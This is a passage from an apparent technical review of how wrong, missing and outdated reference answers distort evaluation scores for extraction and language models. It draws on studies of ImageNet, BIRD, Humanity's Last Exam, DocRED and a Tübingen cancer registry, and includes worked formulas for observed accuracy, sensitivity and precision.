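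Each of those four fields also contains several details, and one wrong detail fails the whole field. In the sample claim, a policy starts on 25 September 2024 and is valid for one year. The reference gives the expiry date as 25 September 2025, but an insurer might well answer the 24th. Cleanlab's references are probably much better than the ones they replace, though it hasn't published an error rate for them either. Goh and Mueller also don't report how the same models score on the old labels, so their results don't show how much the errors in those labels lowered the scores.

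### How often people extract the wrong value

Research on medical literature has measured how often people make errors when extracting data. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) needed a reference set to test whether language models could detect 13 practices, such as sharing data or registering a study in advance, in 303 articles. They took more care than most evaluators. Three master's students practised on 10 articles, two people independently extracted data from every article, and a more experienced researcher settled disagreements.

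That researcher later re-checked some of the labels after seeing the models' output. He corrected 21 of 66 labels for data sharing (32%), 10 of 60 for the use of a reporting guideline and 10 of 55 for registration. Vinatier and colleagues attribute much of the data-sharing problem to differing definitions rather than oversight. The field had three possible values: open, available on request and not shared. Without a written rule, an article whose authors promise to consider requests could reasonably count as sharing or as not sharing.

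These rates are probably higher than those for the whole reference set, because the researcher checked only articles where a model had returned a negative answer, and only on criteria that looked easy but on which the models had done badly. If all the labels he didn't check were right, the error rate for data sharing would be 7% (21 of 303 articles), so the true rate is probably between 7% and 32%.

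Vinatier and colleagues also cite error rates of 15% to over 40% for extraction by a single reviewer. Their source is Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a review of six studies of how people extract data from clinical trials. That range doesn't appear in the review. The figures that do appear measure different things:

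| Study in the review | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll, 2013 | Values that differed from the researchers' own extraction, by outcome and review | 8% to 42% |
| Horton, 2010 | Median errors per reviewer, at three levels of experience | 24% to 28% |
| Jones, 2005 | Systematic reviews with at least one error | 50% |

Carroll's study compared three reviews of the same eight hip-replacement trials. The researchers used their own review as the reference and counted every departure from it as an error. The 42% is for selection errors, where another reviewer had taken a different outcome measure or time point from the same paper. For plain inaccuracy, the range was 8% to 17%. All the percentages fit a base of 24 values, so the 42% is probably ten values. The "up to 50%" in the abstract by Mathes and colleagues comes from Jones's 50%. That figure is the share of reviews with at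 least one error, so a review with hundreds of values counts even if only one is wrong.

The Jones figure is uncertain. Mathes and colleagues give the number of reviews as 42 in their text and 34 in their table. Carroll's *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites what seems to be the same study as finding errors in 20 of 34 reviews (59%). One author extracted the data for Mathes and colleagues' tables and a second verified them.

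Horton found that people who had worked on reviews for years made about as many mistakes as beginners, getting roughly one value in four wrong, though they worked faster. Having two people extract independently reduces errors somewhat. In another study that Mathes and colleagues review, having one person extract and a second check produced about 22% more errors than having two people work separately.

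These rates are themselves measured against a reference, since in each study somebody decided which extraction was correct. They also come from trial results, where a reviewer often has to choose among several outcomes and convert the statistics. By contrast, the radiologists Fink and colleagues tested on templated scan reports were wrong on only 0.5% of entries. Error rates vary so widely that an evaluator can't assume a rate from someone else's documents applies to their own.

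### Errors in well-known test sets

Machine-learning researchers began to take the problem seriously after *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported errors in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Northcutt and colleagues used a model's predicted probabilities to flag labels that looked wrong, and for most collections they showed every flagged item to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and the rate for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was 5.8%.

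These are minimum figures because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. In more than half of those cases, the photograph fit two labels equally well, so the share with a plainly wrong label is much lower.

Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the ranking of 34 models. But on the corrected images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. The best model by the original labels came 29th by the corrected ones, and the worst came first. Some of this reversal is automatic, because a model that reproduces a wrong label can't also give the right one. But on those images, the models that ranked highest by the original labels led because they repeated the annotators' errors. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that one small model would overtake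 a larger one if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

More recent audits of language model benchmarks have found errors at much higher rates, partly because the questions are harder and partly because the auditors count more things as errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) checked two benchmarks in which models translate sentences into formal logic, and found annotation errors in about 42% of the items in each. Correcting these errors raised the models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

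Estimates of the error rate in BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, depend heavily on the auditor. An earlier audit found errors in 32% of a 498-question selection. Jin and colleagues found errors in 53% of the same questions, using an AI agent to flag suspected errors and people to make the decisions. They counted questions with more than one reasonable interpretation as faulty, and these made up 78 of their 263 faulty items. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark, they found errors in 63% of the 121 questions with public answers. *SALUS* (2026), an automated audit, estimates an error rate of 37% for BIRD's full development set of 1,534 questions.

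Auditors also use models to find errors without reading every item. Land and Bikel gave 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks to 114 models and flagged those on which stronger models matched the reference less often than weaker ones. On a hard question with a correct label, the stronger models match it more often. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled. But these opinions are not very independent of the flags, which were themselves based on strong models' disagreement with the label.

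An audit by models can also miss errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. Correcting the labels according to the judges' verdicts changed the best model's score by only 0.4 points.

### Whether corrections change the ranking

Errors in scores don't affect which model comes out best if they are the same size for every model. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, comes fairly close to this. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of the questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on all the text-only questions and on the subset where *HLE-Verified* changed the question or the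 answer.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

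Every model gained 8 to 12 points after the corrections. The order on the full set stayed the same except that one tie was broken, but the gaps between models changed. DeepSeek was five points behind Qwen on the original questions and less than two behind on the corrected ones. On the changed items, GPT-5.2 went from third to first.

Some of these gains come from better questions, because the editors also repaired questions that nobody could have answered as written. They used strong models to propose and check repairs, so the new answers may be biased towards what such models produce. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen's gain was among the smaller ones.

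BIRD's leaderboard changed much more after correction. Jin and colleagues took a random 100 questions from the development set, corrected the 48 that had faults and re-ran 16 text-to-SQL systems. On average, 16 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8 went from right to wrong. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Another system improved slightly but fell from fourth to thirteenth because the others improved more.

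With 100 questions, each answer is worth one percentage point, so closely ranked systems can easily change places. But the small sample doesn't explain the whole reshuffle, because the ranking on the 100 original questions correlated well with the ranking on the full set (0.85, where 1 means the same order) and only weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32). Besides correcting the reference queries, Jin and colleagues reworded 19 questions and altered the database for six, so the corrected set was a somewhat different test.

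The two benchmarks probably differ because the models on Humanity's Last Exam were up to 20 points apart and the errors lowered all their scores by similar amounts. On BIRD, the corrections raised some systems' scores by 19 points and lowered others by 4, enough to reorder systems with close scores. If many of an extraction team's reference answers are wrong, correcting them could likewise reverse the ranking of two models a point or two apart.

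## Missing and out-of-date reference answers

A reference set can also omit an answer that the document contains, or include one that was correct when recorded but no longer is. These faults affect the score differently from a wrong entry.

Suppose the invoice does have a purchase order number, in small type in the footer, but the annotator overlooked it and left the reference answer blank. A model that extracts all five fields correctly has its purchase order number counted as a false positive. Its precision is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89, the same as for a model that made the number up. A model that misses the number too scores 1.00 on every measure.

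A wrong reference entry doesn't reward omission in this way. If the annotator had mistyped the date, a model that read it correctly would lose both precision and recall, but a model that left it blank would also lose recall.

Missing reference answers add up on longer documents. Suppose a contract states ten facts. A cautious model returns five of them, a thorough model returns all ten, and neither makes a mistake. The table gives precision, recall and F1.

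| Facts in the reference | Cautious model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Six, chosen at random | 0.60 / 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 1.00 / 0.75 |
| The six easiest to find | 1.00 / 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.60 / 1.00 / 0.75 |

If the reference omits facts at random, both models' precision falls to 0.60, the share of facts it contains, and their recall doesn't change. The thorough model's F1 falls twice as much as the cautious model's but is still higher. The ranking reverses only if the recorded facts are the easy ones, which the cautious model also finds. This is probably the usual case, because annotators are most likely to miss facts that are hard to find.

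### What an empty cell can mean

An empty cell in a reference set may mean that an annotator searched the document and found no value, that the document gives the value as unknown, that the field doesn't apply, or that nobody filled in the cell. If the annotator searched properly and the document has no value, any value the model returns is invented. If the document has "date of birth: not known", the right extraction is "unknown", and a model that returns nothing has missed it. If nobody filled in the cell, the item can't count for or against the model until someone reads the document. An evaluator who stores all four cases as the same blank can't tell them apart later without reopening the documents.

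Evaluators who use a language model as a judge face the same choice when an answer goes beyond the reference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on a system for maintaining documentation, uses a judge that compares each claim in a support reply with an expert's reply. The judge labels a claim "incorrect" only if the expert contradicts it, and "unverifiable" if the expert didn't address it.

*WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question answering on company documents, uses the same three labels and instructs its judge not to penalize correct information beyond the reference. Its score is one minus the share of incorrect claims, so an unverifiable claim counts as much as a correct one. An answer with one correct and one incorrect claim scores 0.5, but adding eight unverifiable claims would raise its score to 0.9. Excluding unverifiable claims from the calculation would remove this reward, but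 the model would still not be penalized for inventing them. Evaluators who exclude them should at least report how many they excluded.

### The Tübingen study

A reference can have many gaps when staff fill it in during routine work, as happened with one cancer registry. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could complete the registry from doctors' notes at the University Hospital in Tübingen. The test covered 100 prostate cancer patients who had radiotherapy on an MR-Linac, a treatment machine with a built-in MRI scanner. The reference was the data that nurses and physicians had already entered for these patients in MOMENTUM, an international research registry.

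The registry has 61 parameters per patient, such as the tumour stage, the PSA level (PSA is a blood marker for prostate cancer) and the ECOG score, which grades how well a patient manages daily life. Because many patients hadn't had every follow-up visit, only about 62% of the possible values existed. The team developed its prompts on the first 90 patients, with 287 notes in German, and tested them on the last ten, with 36 notes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read each note five times, and the team took the majority answer. If a note lacked a value, the model was supposed to return a default.

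Nachbar and colleagues sorted the results into six scenarios:

| Registry | Model | Name in the study | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a value | the same value | Match on Value | 75.2% | 79% |
| "unknown" | default | Match on Default | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| "unknown" | a value | LLM Adds Value on Default | 2.1% | 3% |
| never filled in | a value | LLM Adds Value on Not Filled | 4.7% | 2.5% |
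| a value | default | Ground Truth Specific, LLM Default | 1.5% | 2% |
| a value | a different value | Mismatch on Value | 8.1% | 8.6% |

The first two rows add up to the headline accuracy, 83.6% in development and 83.8% in testing. In the development data, the model's output did not match the registry on 16.4% of items. In about four in ten of those mismatches (6.8% of all items), the registry value was missing.

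Dates of ECOG assessments matched least often, some of them on only 17% of items. The team therefore rechecked the notes of 24 patients who had no baseline ECOG date in the registry but had one from the model. For 23 of them, the notes contained a date that the staff had not entered. The model's date was right in only 14 of these 23 cases (61%), according to the paper's own table, although Nachbar and colleagues describe these dates as found by the model. Three more were within 14 days, the study's tolerance for dates, and five were off by 29 to 87 days. In the remaining case the model had found nothing and returned its default, 1 January 1901, which the study apparently counted as a value the model had added because it looks like any other date.

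Almost all the blank cells were gaps in the registry, but the model filled many of them incorrectly. Counting all 24 dates as false positives would therefore understate the model's performance, and counting the 23 as successes would overstate it.

For the ten test patients, an experienced medical physicist checked every reference value against the notes. About 7.5% needed changing, mostly diagnosis dates and baseline ECOG dates. Some corrections replaced a value, while others filled in one that the registry had left blank or marked "unknown". Against the corrected answers, the routine entries were about 92.5% right and the model 83.8%, so the staff were still clearly more accurate. Both figures are rough because they come from only ten patients at one hospital.

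Checking the reference also changes how to interpret a value that the model gives but the reference lacks. In the development data, Nachbar and colleagues treat such a value as an entry the registry may have missed. In the checked test data, they call such values hallucinations and attribute most of them to the model confusing two kinds of tumour stage.

A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model scored lower, at 82.2% in development and 80% in testing. It matched about as many values but filled in more cells that were blank in the registry. Some of the drop on the development data may come from correct values that the registry was missing. Such values are unlikely to explain the larger drop on the test data, where the physicist had already filled the gaps.

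### DocRED and its missing relations

Researchers have measured the effect of missing answers most thoroughly in relation extraction, where a model lists the relations between entities in a text, such as who is married to whom. The standard test collection, DocRED, dates from 2019 and has 5,053 Wikipedia articles and 96 types of relation. An average article has 19.5 entities, or about 360 pairs to check, which makes 1.8 million pairs for the whole collection. To save work, the builders used an existing model and Wikidata, a public database of facts, to propose relations. Annotators then deleted wrong proposals and added missing relations.

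In practice they added very few. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts label 96 of the articles from scratch, which took about half an hour per article. The annotators had kept 1,167 of the relations proposed by the software and added 47, for a total of 1,214. The experts' version has 3,308, so almost two-thirds were missing. Huang and colleagues blame the procedure, because annotators can find missing relations only by checking the entity pairs one by one, which the procedure was meant to avoid. The gaps also aren't random, since the annotators' labels over-represent well-known entities and common types of relation.

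They then scored five models, all trained on DocRED's original labels, against both versions of the 96 articles. The table gives each model's original score, then its new one, in per cent.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 50.2 → 66.6 | 46.7 → 22.8 | 48.4 → 33.9 |
| GAIN | 60.0 → 81.1 | 56.8 → 28.1 | 58.3 → 41.8 |
| ATLOP | 66.3 → 90.3 | 59.1 → 29.5 | 62.5 → 44.5 |
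| SSAN | 63.1 → 84.5 | 61.3 → 30.1 | 62.2 → 44.4 |
| DocuNet | 66.9 → 89.1 | 59.9 → 29.3 | 63.2 → 44.1 |

About 71% of ATLOP's apparent false positives were true relations. But its recall halved once the missing relations were added to the reference, because it had learned from DocRED's training labels to ignore the kinds of relation that annotators had left out. So the incomplete reference understated these models' precision and overstated their recall, and on balance made their overall scores too high. A general-purpose language model that never trained on DocRED's labels would probably lose precision against the incomplete reference too, but gain much less recall.

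*Revisiting DocRED* (2022) re-annotated 4,053 of the articles, adding missed relations, and released the result as Re-DocRED. Researchers still use both versions. *Relation as a Prior* (2025), for example, tests its method on each, although the development articles average 12.3 relations in DocRED and 34.6 in Re-DocRED. *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) finds that missing relations are widespread in both versions and uses language models to fill them in.

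Which method scores best can depend on the version of the reference answers. In *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, Sun (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on 998 DocRED articles with eight methods and scored the same outputs against both versions. The table gives the F1 for four of the methods, with their ranks among the eight in brackets.

| Method | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine: the model criticizes and revises its answer | 0.329 (1st) | 0.272 (5th) |
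| Reflexion, a similar method | 0.327 (2nd) | 0.277 (4th) |
| One pass, no revision | 0.298 (4th) | 0.286 (3rd) |
| Revision after a program lists broken rules | 0.294 (5th) | 0.296 (1st) |

Self-Refine looked best on DocRED partly because it deletes relations. Of the 6,942 it removed, 14% were true according to DocRED and 31% according to Re-DocRED. Deleting a true relation that DocRED's annotators had missed improves the score against DocRED. The largest part of Self-Refine's gain on DocRED, though, came from producing fewer entity names that the scorer couldn't recognize. On Re-DocRED, the winning method's lead over a single pass is too small to be conclusive. Re-DocRED also changed some of the entities, so missing relations may not explain the whole reversal.

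The same thing can happen in training. Sun trained a smaller model with rewards based partly on its agreement with DocRED's answers, and its F1 rose by 0.025, but the gain disappeared when the model was scored against Re-DocRED. The model returned 18% fewer relations after training, and about a fifth of the dropped relations were true.

Sun also proposes a way to detect gaps without rereading any documents. If a reference lists A as the spouse of B, it should also list B as the spouse of A, and a program can count the relations that such rules imply but the reference lacks. The count fell from 1.71 per 100 relations in DocRED to 0.26 in Re-DocRED. But the check misses nearly all the gaps. Re-DocRED added about 185 relations for every 100 in DocRED, so a reference that passes the check could still lack most of the relations in the documents.

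### Documents that nobody judged

Retrieval tests, which measure how well a search system finds relevant documents, usually have incomplete references because people can't judge every document for every query. Organizers typically collect the top results from the participating systems and have people judge only those. If the scoring treats unjudged documents as irrelevant, a later system that finds relevant documents outside this pool will score lower than it should.

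*Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) measures the problem with Unjudged@k, the average number of unjudged documents among a system's top k results. To simulate a new system, it removes one system's contributions from the pool, counts the documents left unjudged, and has a language model judge them. It then compares how systems rank under the original and the completed judgments. *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) similarly uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can read images as well as text, to assess medical documents that people had not judged.

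An extraction team could count the values each model returns that have no counterpart in the reference. If one model returns three such values per document and another returns thirty, their precision scores aren't comparable until someone has checked a sample of those values against the documents.

### Scoring the reference against itself

An evaluator can find out how much of a low score comes from the scoring procedure by scoring the reference answers as if a model had produced them. With a simple matching rule, they should score 100%. Sun tried something similar on DocRED and found that perfect predictions could reach an F1 of only 0.972, because 413 entity names could refer to more than one entity. Adding a number to each of these names raised the maximum to 1.

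Giordano and Razniewski (2026) ran the test on a more complicated procedure in *Beyond Questions*. Their benchmark prompts a model to state all the facts it can about a subject, such as a person or a building, and checks each statement against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A search program picks the ten most relevant passages, and a second model judges whether they support the statement. The researchers also used a language model to extract reference facts from the articles and from snippets of the web pages. They submitted these facts for scoring for 500 subjects.

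| Facts submitted | Number | Judged as supported |
|---|---|---|
| Reference facts from Wikipedia | 7,479 | 91.5% |
| All reference facts, Wikipedia and web | 45,312 | 64.1% |
| Wikipedia facts with a value swapped in from another subject | 3,065 | 2.2% |

The judge almost never accepted a false fact, but the procedure rejected more than a third of the facts in its own reference. Giordano and Razniewski attribute most of these rejections to searches that missed the right passage and to irrelevant or garbled facts from the web pages. Only 56.2% of the facts from the web pages passed.

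GPT-5.4 reached a precision of 84.4% and GPT-5 Nano 92.8%, presumably because models mostly state well-known facts that are easy to find in the texts. Scaling the models' results up as if 64.1% were the highest possible score would therefore be a mistake. The Wikipedia figure is a better guide to the maximum. Facts taken directly from Wikipedia pass only 91.5% of the time, so a difference between two models that both score about 90% means little.

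The test also produced a recall of 92.9%. The judge checked for each reference fact in a list that contained it, so the missing 7% probably comes from judge errors.

A reference scored against itself gets full marks even when an answer is missing, as the invoice reference would without its purchase order number. To estimate the gaps, Giordano and Razniewski expanded the collection of web pages for 100 subjects and found that 20 pages held only 41% of the information in 200. A true statement that appears only in the other 180 pages lowers a model's precision. Across the 20 models they tested, the texts contradicted 11.5% of statements and neither supported nor contradicted 24.2%, so most apparent errors were statements that the judge could neither confirm nor refute.

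### Three dates

Reference answers can also go out of date. Whether they do depends on the date of the document version the model reads, the date the reference answer applies to and the date of the test. If a model and an annotator read the same copy of an invoice, the date of the test doesn't matter, because the total on that copy never changes. Problems can arise when the dates differ, as in these cases based on the paper invoice.

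| What changed | Reference | Model's correct output |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier reissued the invoice, and the model reads the new version | 1,200.00 | 1,300.00 |
| The reference comes from the buyer's ledger, which now includes a refund | 1,150.00 | 1,200.00 |
| The buyer redefined "total" as the sum before tax | 1,200.00 | 1,000.00 |

In each case a right answer counts as wrong. After the reissue or the change of definition, a model that returned the outdated value would be scored as correct.

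Reference answers for contracts are especially likely to be out of date, because an amendment may change one clause and leave the rest in force. For example, the current rent may be in a letter signed years after the lease. An annotator who saw only the lease will disagree with a model that read both, and two annotators given different documents will disagree with each other. The reference therefore has to specify which documents count and as of what date.

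Web pages change without notice. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied a retrieval test built from questions about LangChain, a software toolkit, and compared the documentation from October 2024 with that from October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. For one question about loading PDF files, LangChain supplied 92% of the relevant documents in 2024. A year later, the relevant documents were spread over six repositories, and the largest share came from LlamaIndex, a competitor.

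The newer documentation still supported all but one of the 640 key facts needed to answer 203 questions. After a language model judged the documents afresh, the ranking of search systems was nearly the same by one measure (a rank correlation of 0.98) and less stable by another (0.69). This is good evidence that an evaluator can renew a reference after the documents change. It doesn't show that the 2024 judgments would have worked on the 2025 documents, and a 2024 list of relevant files would have included many that no longer existed.

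### Outdated answers in factuality benchmarks

A benchmark's answers can go out of date when its questions are about the world rather than about a document. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used sets of factual questions. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then compared the stored answers with current ones found by searching the web in July 2025. One of the sets, SelfAware, still gives China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

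| Benchmark | Released | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated among those | Outdated among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The range of 24% to 64% is the share of outdated answers among questions whose answers can change, and the share among all questions is much lower. The effect on scores is smaller still, because an outdated reference answer lowers a model's score only when the model gives the current answer. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, which is at most about 4.5% of all questions in any benchmark.

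The reported rates of outdated answers are probably overestimates. When people checked 105 of the web answers, they judged about 10% to be wrong, and each wrong answer could make a valid stored answer look outdated. The BoolQ figure is particularly doubtful because its questions are yes-or-no. A stored answer is outdated only if the correct answer has flipped, and it is hard to believe that this happened for almost two-thirds of the questions in six years. Random answers would have disagreed with the stored ones only half the time.

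BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues found that models agreed more with the outdated answers when they could see the passage. One Qwen model's agreement with current facts was 2.7 points higher than its agreement with the benchmark when it could not see the passage, and 12.2 points lower when it could. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a further distortion, but in data extraction it would be the right behaviour, because the model is supposed to report what the document says.

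### Dates, snapshots and versions

The simplest remedy is to store a date with each answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does this in a benchmark of claims taken from language models' answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. Each label applies at a stated time, so a later change in the facts doesn't make it wrong. For an extraction field such as a company's address, the evaluator can record a date when the address was valid and ask the model for the address on that date.

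An evaluator can also keep the old answer next to the new one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), which studies how outdated documents mislead models in medicine, law, code and policy, classifies each answer as timely, superseded or unclear. This distinguishes a model that relied on an old document from one that made something up. The labels take some care to apply, since two doctoral students initially agreed on only 76% of 200 answers, and a further review settled the other 48.

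If the documents can change, the evaluator should keep a snapshot, an exact copy of what the annotators read, as well as dating the answers. For their two collections, Kuissi and colleagues used the last commit (a saved state of a software repository) before each cut-off date, and identified every passage by its repository, file and position. Giordano and Razniewski collected their texts in March 2026 and released them as a fixed set, which they used to test models that September and October. They estimate that facts are likely to change soon for about a quarter of their subjects, so a model with newer knowledge could lose marks on those, though every model is given the same texts.

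The field list and the reference set need version numbers because definitions change. If a buyer redefines "total", the old answers remain correct under the old definition, and overwriting them would make last year's scores impossible to reproduce. Each score should also be reported with the version used, since identical outputs can get an F1 of 0.33 on DocRED and 0.27 on Re-DocRED.

Sun recommends publishing the model's predictions for each document along with the score. Anyone can then rescore them once a better reference appears, without running the model again. This is especially useful for commercial models, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn by then.

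## What independent reference errors do to a score

A wrong, missing or outdated reference answer changes the result on one item. If these errors are independent, meaning the model is no more likely to fail where the reference is wrong than elsewhere, a rough estimate of how often the reference is right is enough to work out their effect on the whole score. Independence is a fair assumption for a mistyped date or a skipped line, which have little to do with how hard the document is to read. It doesn't fit every error, since Northcutt and colleagues found that most label errors in common benchmarks were systematic rather than random. But independent errors have exact formulas, which make it easier to see what changes when the model and the reference make the same mistakes.

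### The agreement formula

Let a be the model's true accuracy and r the share of items on which the reference is right. Suppose the field is a yes/no question, such as whether a contract is signed. The output and the reference agree if both are right, which happens on a share a·r of the items. They also agree if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. So

observed score = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

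In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) works through a case with 1,000 items, where the classifier is right on 80% and the reference on 90%. Both are right on 720 items and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 740 and the observed accuracy is 74%.

An invoice number has many possible wrong values, so a model that misreads 2041 as 2014 matches a wrong reference only if the annotator made the same mistake. The second term is therefore close to zero, and the observed score is close to a·r, or 72% in Foody's case. A field with five options falls in between, at about 72.5% if the wrong options are equally likely.

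Mistakes in matching have a similar effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general formula for a language model that judges answers as right or wrong:

observed score = a × (share of right outputs accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. The yes/no formula is the special case in which a reference accepts a share r of right outputs and 1 − r of wrong ones, which moves the crossover to 50%. For fields with many possible values, the crossover is near zero. Independent reference errors therefore lower the score of almost any model accurate enough to be worth testing.

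Whether correcting for reference errors raises or lowers a good score depends on whether the system's errors are random departures from the truth or from the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a correction that lowers it. The paper measures accuracy against labels written by a language model, then estimates accuracy against human labels from how often the two kinds of label agree. If they agree only half the time, the estimate is 50% whatever the original score was. This is how the yes/no formula behaves with the observed score in place of a. The correction is right for a system that learned to imitate the machine-written labels and departs from them at random. When a model reads the document itself, its errors are departures from the truth rather than from the reference, so its true accuracy is higher than its observed score.

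### The score ceiling and shrinking gaps

A perfect model has a = 1, so both versions of the formula give it a score of r. If 95% of the reference answers are right, a perfect model scores 95%, and no model with independent errors has a higher expected score. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, treats a score well above this ceiling as a warning sign. Its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a measured accuracy much higher than that would mean the model was agreeing with the labellers' errors.

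The table shows the scores that models of different accuracy would get, on average, against a reference that is right 90% of the time.

| True accuracy | Observed, yes/no field | Observed, field with many values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Independent reference errors shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. On a yes/no field, the gap is multiplied by 2r − 1, where r is the share of reference answers that are correct. Here r is 0.9, so a true gap of five points appears as four. If the reference were right 75% of the time, the gap would halve. On a field with many values, the factor is r, so the same five-point gap appears as four and a half.

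The shrinkage looks small in percentage points but is large relative to strong models' error rates. Suppose one model gets 2% of invoice numbers wrong, its successor gets 1% wrong, and the reference is wrong on 3%. The observed error rates are 4.9% and 4.0%. The new model makes half as many errors, but its observed error rate is only about a fifth lower.

A team that scores the two models on different sets of documents would need about three times as many items to detect this improvement as it would with a perfect reference. Testing both models on the same documents avoids nearly all of that increase, because a wrong invoice number in the reference usually causes both models to be marked wrong and so favours neither.

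### Sensitivity and precision

The accuracy formula treats all reference errors alike, but when a field is absent from most documents, it matters a lot whether the reference missed a value that was there or recorded one that wasn't.

Suppose a law firm is checking 1,000 contracts for an exclusivity clause, and 50 of them contain one, so the prevalence is 5%. The model finds 98% of the clauses (its sensitivity) and correctly reports no clause in 99% of the other contracts (its specificity). The reference answers come from a paralegal with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

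Of the 50 contracts with the clause, the paralegal marks 45 and misses 5. Of the 950 without it, the paralegal wrongly marks 9.5 on average. The model finds 49 of the 50 and also wrongly marks 9.5. Because the errors are independent, each group splits in proportion:

| | Reference: clause | Reference: no clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: clause | 44.2 | 14.3 | 58.5 |
| Model: no clause | 10.3 | 931.2 | 941.5 |
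| Total | 54.5 | 945.5 | 1,000 |

The observed sensitivity is 44.2 / 54.5, or 81.1%, although the model finds 98% of the clauses. The observed precision is 44.2 / 58.5, or 75.5%, against a true precision of 49 / 58.5, or 83.8%. The observed F1 is 0.78, against a true F1 of 0.90. Even a perfect model would have an observed sensitivity of only 82.6%, precision of 90% and F1 of 0.86.

Overall accuracy falls only from 98.95% to 97.5%, because most contracts have no clause and both the model and the paralegal usually record that correctly.

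The same calculation works for any rates. Write p for the prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and add M for the model and R for the reference. The share of documents that both mark as positive is

B = p·SeM·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpM)(1 − SpR)

and from this

observed sensitivity = B / (p·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR))

observed precision = B / (p·SeM + (1 − p)(1 − SpM))

The two kinds of reference error lower different scores. The reference includes 9.5 clauses the paralegal invented. The model rightly doesn't find them, but each one counts as a miss, so they lower its sensitivity. The five clauses the paralegal missed lower its precision, as gaps in a reference usually do.

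If a reference misses some true cases but never gives a false positive, independent errors don't change a test's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test detects half of the typhoid cases and gives no false positives. A new test with independent errors still shows its true sensitivity of 80%. Its specificity appears to be 82.2%, although the figures imply a true value of 90%, because patients whom the new test detects but the reference missed are counted as false positives.

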